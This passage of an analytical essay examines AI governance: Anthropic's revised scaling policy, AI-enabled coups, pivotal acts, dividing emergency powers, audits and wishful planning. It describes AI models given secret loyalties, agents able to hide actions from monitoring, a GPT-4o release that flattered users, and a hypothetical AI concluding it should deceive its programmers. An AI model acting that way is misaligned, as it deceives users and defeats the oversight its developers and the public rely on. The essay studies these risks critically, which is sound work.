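Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, so they did little to persuade others of the danger. The US political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections without government help. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

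Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The July 2026 version makes two narrower promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that doubles the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

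The promise about having a lead would rarely apply in a close race, because a company with rivals a few months behind could seldom be sure that they would not catch up soon. The promise to match competitors could help maintain strong protections where they already existed, but it could not make a careless industry adopt them. If three developers all made this promise and two had strong protections, the third would have to match them. If none had strong protections, none would have to go first.

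Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a long pause, during which a careful developer could lose its influence. It is weaker for a pause of a few weeks, as both companies showed that summer. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The old policy did have some value, since it led Anthropic to build better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic did not need the agreement of anyone who had relied on the promise to withdraw it. Its chief executive and one other officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up.

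In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed only to let the evaluators observe, without the power to stop anything. Employees who had asked in July for a way to slow the whole industry still did not have one.

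### How a protector could keep its power

A developer or government that could stop every rival AI project would have no equal left to restrain it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep working, and any of them might refuse or warn others. Suppose each participant has a 10% chance of exposing the plot. A plot that needs 50 people then has a 0.5% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 59%.

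Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways in which AI could make this possible. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed until the army had put them in charge of its robots. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to become too powerful for anyone to resist.

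A pivotal act would deliberately leave a few people with the best AI, since it would close every competing project. Davidson and his co-authors instead want developers to share their most capable systems with several parties that can check each other, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers. But every additional party with a very powerful AI might misuse it or lose control of it. One compromise would be for several institutions to jointly supervise a single project, without each being able to build its own system. Whoever physically controlled the computers would still have an advantage over the rest.

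A pivotal act requires an AI that will reliably overpower unwilling opponents on its makers' orders, and such an AI could also carry out a coup. People who fear misaligned AI do have a reason to worry less about coups, since an AI that nobody can control is no use to a dictator, but that reason doesn't help anyone who is planning a pivotal act. The more likely the plan is to work, the more seriously its supporters have to take the danger of a coup.

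The danger can outweigh the benefit even if the protector is probably honest. If an action lowers the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, the action does more harm than good once the protector has more than a 20% chance of keeping power permanently.

### Dividing power and making it expire

Giving emergency powers to several people makes abuse harder, but it can also prevent them from acting when they should. Suppose that each of three officials independently approves a necessary action 90% of the time and an unjustified one 10% of the time, and that the powers lapse every year unless the officials renew them under the same rule.

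| Who must approve | Necessary action goes ahead | Unjustified action goes ahead | Necessary powers survive five renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen official | 90% | 10% | 59% |
| Two of three | 97% | 3% | 87% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% | 21% |

Requiring two of the three officials to agree works well here, but only because they judge independently. The Super Intelligence Force would not meet this condition if it gained emergency powers. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office, and Clayton. The same president chose all four for the task, and the force reports to him and his chief of staff. To divide authority properly, a government would have to include people the president could not dismiss, such as judges or opposition leaders in Congress.

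An expiry date restrains the holder of an emergency power only if someone else decides whether to renew that power. American presidents can renew national emergencies themselves, and they have renewed the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after about four years. By then Hitler's supporters held every seat in parliament, and they renewed it. A protector that had used its AI to gain control of a legislature could have its own powers renewed in the same way.

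A halt to AI development might also have to last for decades, and a strict renewal rule could end it too soon. In the example, necessary powers that need unanimous renewal last five years only 21% of the time. Governments could avoid this by giving different powers different time limits. The authority to sabotage or attack a project could lapse within weeks, while inspections of large data centres, which are much less dangerous if abused, could continue for years.

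### Outside audit

Outside auditors have already found problems inside an AI company. METR and Redwood Research, which both study the safety of advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the auditors found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the auditors it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

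Auditors like these could warn the public that a company was misusing its AI, but could not make it stop. They would have to watch the company's leaders as well as its models. Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to search models for secret loyalties. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that even a chief executive could not easily bypass, but does not promise to follow all its industry recommendations if other companies don't.

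Insiders can also notice abuse, if they know enough. Until July, Anthropic's policy required it to show its complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while the others see a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic says the change protects highly sensitive information, which is a reasonable aim, but fewer people could now spot something the company's leaders wanted to hide.

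### Promises made in advance

A developer could try to reassure others by promising beforehand how it would use its power. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has sketched such promises for a developer that can build an aligned AI alone but can't arrange an international project. The most important is that nobody should predictably regret supporting the developer or failing to oppose it.

Under Kosoy's proposal, the developer would obey international law, and local law where the two are consistent. It would share medical cures and cheap food, compensate economies it disrupted, and generally avoid changing the balance of power between countries. It would use superhuman persuasion only to argue for valid conclusions with valid arguments. It would build space colonies for people who wanted a different life.

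These promises might reduce the hostility that Critch expects a pivotal act to provoke. But Kosoy allows the developer to break any law if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war. Kosoy's example is sabotaging a laboratory that is about to build a deadly AI, when persuasion has failed and the authorities won't act in time. The developer would therefore renounce drastic action in general but keep the right to take it in the case that most worries its rivals. Kosoy mentions a stricter version, in which the exception covers only catastrophes that would spread to the space colonies. A misaligned superintelligence would probably spread to them, so rivals would gain little from the change.

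The plan also needs a better-aligned AI than a narrow pivotal act would, because the AI would have to find its own ways of achieving good results while keeping every promise, and decide when the exception applied. One reader noticed that the main promise, as Kosoy had worded it, would let the developer punish people who had not helped. If two such projects were competing, a bystander would not know which one to support. Kosoy agreed that the developer should also promise not to make threats.

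Enforcement is a bigger problem than wording. Once a developer could overpower everyone else, nobody could force it to keep its promises. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because of competition and politics, even though it still had to obey courts and satisfy customers. A developer without rivals would have even fewer outside reasons to keep a promise. A commitment is more believable if the developer can't break it alone. For example, several independent institutions could each hold part of a digital key that the AI needs to run. The developer would have to hand over those parts before it gained a decisive advantage.

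## How wishful thinking distorts the plans

Wishful thinking can lead people to choose measures that nobody will object to and believe these will be enough to stop misaligned superintelligence. It can also lead to the opposite mistake, in which people choose heroic measures, with themselves as the heroes, and believe these will work. Yudkowsky has warned about both mistakes, and his warnings about heroism apply to the pivotal acts he made famous.

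### Respectable plans that are too weak

Yudkowsky keeps his definition of "pivotal act" narrow because people will be tempted to stretch it, and he calls this a guarded definition. Suppose, for example, that a donor who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher could ask for money to study how self-driving lorries will affect employment. The researcher knows how to write that paper, and it won't unnerve anybody. If the donor objects that it has little to do with extinction, the researcher can reply that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at preventing an AI arms race.

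Even if every step in that argument is true, the paper only adds to what Yudkowsky calls a large pool of goodness, which has many other inputs. If good relations between countries depended equally on 100 things, and the paper improved one of them by 10%, relations would improve by 0.1%. The uploaded researchers in his own example are different, because they wouldn't exist without the pivotal act. He fears that under a looser definition, people would cite the importance of preventing extinction to raise money for work that universities would have done anyway.

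*AGI Ruin* makes a similar complaint about proposals to use AI only for tasks that seem safe but would not stop a rival. Yudkowsky expects every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can respectably propose. If he is right, people who consider only respectable ideas will not find a plan that works, and will be tempted to decide that the problem is easier than it looks.

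The strict definition excludes inspections, a channel for reporting AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers, though a treaty might need all of them. One critic in the online debates says that the idea of a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve, and encourages heroics. A defender answered that vague plans often feel more hopeful only because nobody has worked out the details. The definition is less useful for ruling measures out than for raising a question about each one: if this measure succeeds, what will stop the next dangerous project? The researcher with the lorries has no decent answer, but somebody working on inspections can point to the treaty that inspections would serve.

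### Plans that flatter the people who would act

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people should distrust their own conclusion that it would be right to seize power, because they run on "corrupted hardware". He thinks humans evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they are better than the current rulers, and then to use power for their own benefit, without necessarily planning to. Ancestors who behaved this way left descendants, so the belief tends to appear whether or not it is true.

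A person's belief that seizing power would serve the common good may be weak evidence that it would. Suppose, for illustration, that only 10 of 1,000 chances to seize power for the common good would really do good, and that all 10 look right to the person who has the chance. If bias also makes a fifth of the other 990 look right, then 208 look right in total, but only about 5% of those would do good.

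Yudkowsky therefore recommends a seemingly contradictory rule: for the good of the tribe, don't cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe. He still justifies it by its consequences, because he thinks people who allow themselves exceptions do worse than people who don't. In *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008, he argues that knowing about the bias doesn't let someone reliably correct for it, because the same untrustworthy mind would be making the correction. He has noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for less strictness. He adds that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons nobody had considered.

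The leaders of a developer about to disable its rivals would have concluded that the world will be safest if they alone control the most powerful technology. Critch expects a team in this position to feel that it must use the technology to "finally make a difference". By then its members would have spent years on the plan, and many of those who doubted it would have left.

Yudkowsky exempts AI from his rule because he regards corruption by power as a biological adaptation that would not appear spontaneously in the code of a well-designed AI. A commenter asked whether such corruption might instead come from competition, which could affect rival AIs too. Current models also learn from human writing, so an argument about code written from scratch offers little reassurance about them. The exemption also would not cover the people who gave the AI its orders.

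Yudkowsky doesn't treat the rule as absolute, and the case he finds hardest is an act of preventive sabotage. In 1944 Knut Haukelid and his companions planted a bomb on a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The ferry's watchman found them on board. They told him they were hiding from the Gestapo, and he agreed to say nothing. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission, so he only thanked him and shook his hand. The bombing killed eighteen people. Yudkowsky notes that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet says he "can't say a word against it".

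That seems a fair judgment of the saboteurs, who could not have known how far behind Germany was. But they had London's approval and were fighting a declared war against an occupier. A developer that decided by itself to sabotage a rival would have only its own judgment to rely on.

### How a weak argument comes to look strong

Vague wording makes coercion easier to accept. George Orwell complained in 1946 that governments called the bombing of defenceless villages "pacification". Yudkowsky cited Orwell's essay when he challenged Critch's "AI immune system", which left out what would happen to countries that refused. Plans for drastic action use many such terms. "Enforcement" may mean sanctions or missiles, and MIRI's draft treaty calls air strikes "Protective Actions", though it does state plainly what they include. Supporters can check what they are endorsing by rewriting each step to state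 who does what to whom. "The coalition secures compliance" might become "American aircraft destroy a building with people inside, in a country that signed no agreement". Some plans will still seem right when written this way.

People also criticize other people's plans more harshly than their own. In the dispute over pivotal acts, Critch focused on the problems with a developer acting alone, and Wentworth on the failures of governments. One reader was struck that everyone agreed the task was nearly impossible, yet each person thought the others' ideas were even less feasible than their own.

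Desperation can make a bad plan look like the only sensible one. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes an argument that Yudkowsky often complains about. Someone admits that their plan depends on a doubtful assumption, but says they may as well treat it as true because everyone is doomed if it is false. Card players do something similar when only one card can save them and they play as if they will draw it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that even if betting everything on an improbable assumption were ever sensible, it could be done only once, and that people who argue this way usually lose count of how many such assumptions they have made. If three independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1%.

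There is also usually something left to lose in a desperate situation. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and a drastic plan depends on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the plan guarantees survival, but if it is false, the plan halves the chance of survival to 5%. The overall chance with the plan is 5% plus 95% of 5%, or 9.75%. This is slightly worse than the chance without the plan, even though no other plan could guarantee survival.

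One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that people should break moral rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the odds. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that most people misjudge such small improvements and often mistake a harmful act for a helpful one. The reply is good because nobody can measure an effect that small.

### Multiplying the steps

Plans with many steps fail more often than planners expect. A developer planning a pivotal act might have to build a capable AI before its rivals, align it well enough, keep the plan secret, find every dangerous project, disable them all, avoid starting a war, and prevent anyone from rebuilding. If each of these seven steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 48% chance. At 80% each, it has about a 21% chance. Modest optimism about each step, such as assuming 90% when the true figure is 80%, therefore more than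 doubles the plan's apparent chance of success.

The result depends on the steps being necessary and independent, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Each step 80% likely | Each step 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent steps, all necessary | 21% | 48% |
| One of the seven proves unnecessary | 26% | 53% |
| Every step has an independent backup that is equally likely to work | 75% | 93% |
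| All seven depend on the same thing, so they succeed or fail together | 80% | 90% |

This makes the method easy to abuse. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which put his chance of winning the nomination at no more than 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures he then had at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

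Silver probably failed to account for how much he would learn from each stage. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances in the fifth should be higher. Trump also won so many delegates that the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place. People also like to give middling probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

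Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps is correct if the steps really are necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. Delaney's three-step estimate for MAIM uses steps and probabilities of this kind. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overestimate a plan's chances, since an enthusiast can keep listing alternative routes until success seems almost certain.

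### What psychologists have found

In one of the best-known experiments on over-optimistic planning, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as possible. They took an average of 55.5 days, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. If safety research overran by the same proportion, a team that expected its work to take all of a six-month pause would need almost ten months.

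In one experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. Most talked about their plans for the task, and few mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. In another experiment, some students first recalled how their past assignments had gone and then explained how the present one might go the same way. About 60% of them finished by the time they had predicted, compared with about a third of the other students. People who predicted someone else's completion time instead expected the work to take longer than it did.

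Later studies found the same bias in many other tasks, and some showed that a motive to finish quickly makes it worse. Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald reported in 1997 that people offered money for solving word puzzles quickly predicted faster times but did not work correspondingly faster. Buehler, Deanna Messervey and Griffin found in 2005 that groups discussing a task made more optimistic predictions than their members did separately. But a 2012 review by Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen found that people tend to overestimate how long short tasks will take.

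In a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women's health. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, whereas men's opinions did not depend on how much they drank. In her 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, she concluded that people can believe what they want only if they find a justification that would seem reasonable to someone impartial. They therefore search their memories for supporting evidence and believe they are being objective.

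Intelligence and knowledge may therefore offer little protection, because they help people find good justifications. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had shown something similar in 1979 with 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. All read the same two studies, one on each side, and each group thought the study that agreed with it was better done.

None of these experiments involved a decision about human extinction. A government planning a strike would have experts and more time, but it would also have far stronger motives and few similar cases to learn from.

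### The intelligence on Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how a preventive war can be based on a shared mistake. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that most of the major judgments about Iraq's weapons were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. It blamed "groupthink", in which analysts assumed that Iraq had the weapons and read ambiguous evidence accordingly. They often took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. The agencies had ways of challenging assumptions, such as teams that argue the opposite case, but did not use them. The committee also criticised "layering",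 in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If three judgments are each 80% likely to be right when the earlier ones are, there is only a 51% chance that all three are right, but the final report may sound certain.

The Silberman-Robb presidential commission found in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Much of the case on biological weapons came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who made up his story. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality warranted. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments with unjustified certainty.

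Neither American inquiry found that politicians had forced analysts to change their conclusions, although the Silberman-Robb commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. Most of the analysts were not hoping for a war, but many remembered that their agencies had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. Fear of missing a dangerous AI project could affect judgments in the same way.

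The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the intelligence agencies less certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but would not have reversed their conclusion, since Saddam Hussein had owned such weapons before and was behaving as if he had something to hide. If so, careful methods can't prevent every mistaken war. But a government that had been told Iraq "probably" had the weapons might have given United Nations inspectors, who were already in the country, more time.

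### AI developers' own judgments

Direct evidence of wishful thinking among AI developers is thin, but some of their safety judgments have been too favourable. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively and endorsed some of their harmful ideas. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial had liked it. It began withdrawing the model three days later. In 2026, as already described, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed.

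Wishful thinking would explain both cases, but so would ordinary error. In a broader assessment in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. None scored above a D, although several expected to build AI with human-level abilities within a decade. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had a motive to grade harshly.

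The clearest measurement comes from a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers had misjudged work they had just done themselves, and a developer judging whether its AI is safe enough for a pivotal act would have much less evidence.

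### Remedies

The simplest protection is to write down, well in advance, what would justify acting and what would make the actor stop. *Ethical Injunctions* gives the example of an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers. That conclusion probably means something has gone wrong with the AI's goals, so it should shut down automatically, without reconsidering what is right, because by then it would probably decide to keep running. Similarly, a government could commit to calling off a strike if a second agency disagreed about the danger, or if the target agreed to inspections.

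Such limits fail when the people who want to go ahead can waive them. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in temperatures below 12°C. NASA officials objected, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and all seven astronauts died. The power to stop should therefore belong to someone with no stake in going ahead.

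Outside reviewers help for the same reason. The observers in the 1994 experiments avoided the students' optimism but were too pessimistic, so outsiders should challenge the planners' estimates without replacing them entirely. Reviewers who depend on the planners for money or access may be less independent than they look. Secret plans probably need review the most, but they are the hardest to review because every extra reader could leak them.

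Base rates, the results of similar past efforts, are a good check on confident plans. A 2002 study of 258 large transport projects by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that costs exceeded estimates in almost nine out of ten, by 28% on average. Planners can use such records to correct their budgets. There have been only a handful of preventive strikes, such as those on Osirak and Natanz, and experts still disagree about what they achieved, so planners can choose whichever comparison suits them. They should say which cases they are using before they look at what the cases imply.

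Planners should also identify the step most likely to fail. If a plan has seven steps, six with a 95% chance of success and one with a 30% chance, the whole plan succeeds 22% of the time. Making the six strong steps perfect would raise this only to 30%, while doubling the weak step's chance would raise it to 44%. Yet people prefer to work on the parts they understand. For a pivotal act, the weakest step is probably aligning the AI or preventing others from rebuilding. For a treaty, it is probably dealing with a powerful country that refuses to join.

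The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found in 2010 that premortems reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Lowering confidence does not always make it more accurate, but it is a useful correction for people who start out too sure.

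### Wishful thinking about doing nothing

Showing that someone wants a plan to work does not show that it will fail. A surgeon who earns money from operations may still be right that a patient needs one. If a developer's leaders would enjoy saving the world, that is a reason to check their evidence more carefully, but the evidence may be good.

People who oppose drastic action can be wishful too, because it is pleasant to believe that progress will slow down, that rivals will be careful, or that governments will step in before a disaster. For executives who keep building AI, money and status depend on the belief that their own company is the safe one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind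 both reached it in July 2025. The forecasters may not have been wishful, but a government that relied on them would have thought it had more time than it did.

The same tests therefore apply to waiting. A government that decides to wait should be able to say what it expects to happen, which part is most likely to go wrong, and what would change its mind. "We will act if the danger becomes clear" is as vague as "the coalition secures compliance" until someone defines "clear" and says who would act.
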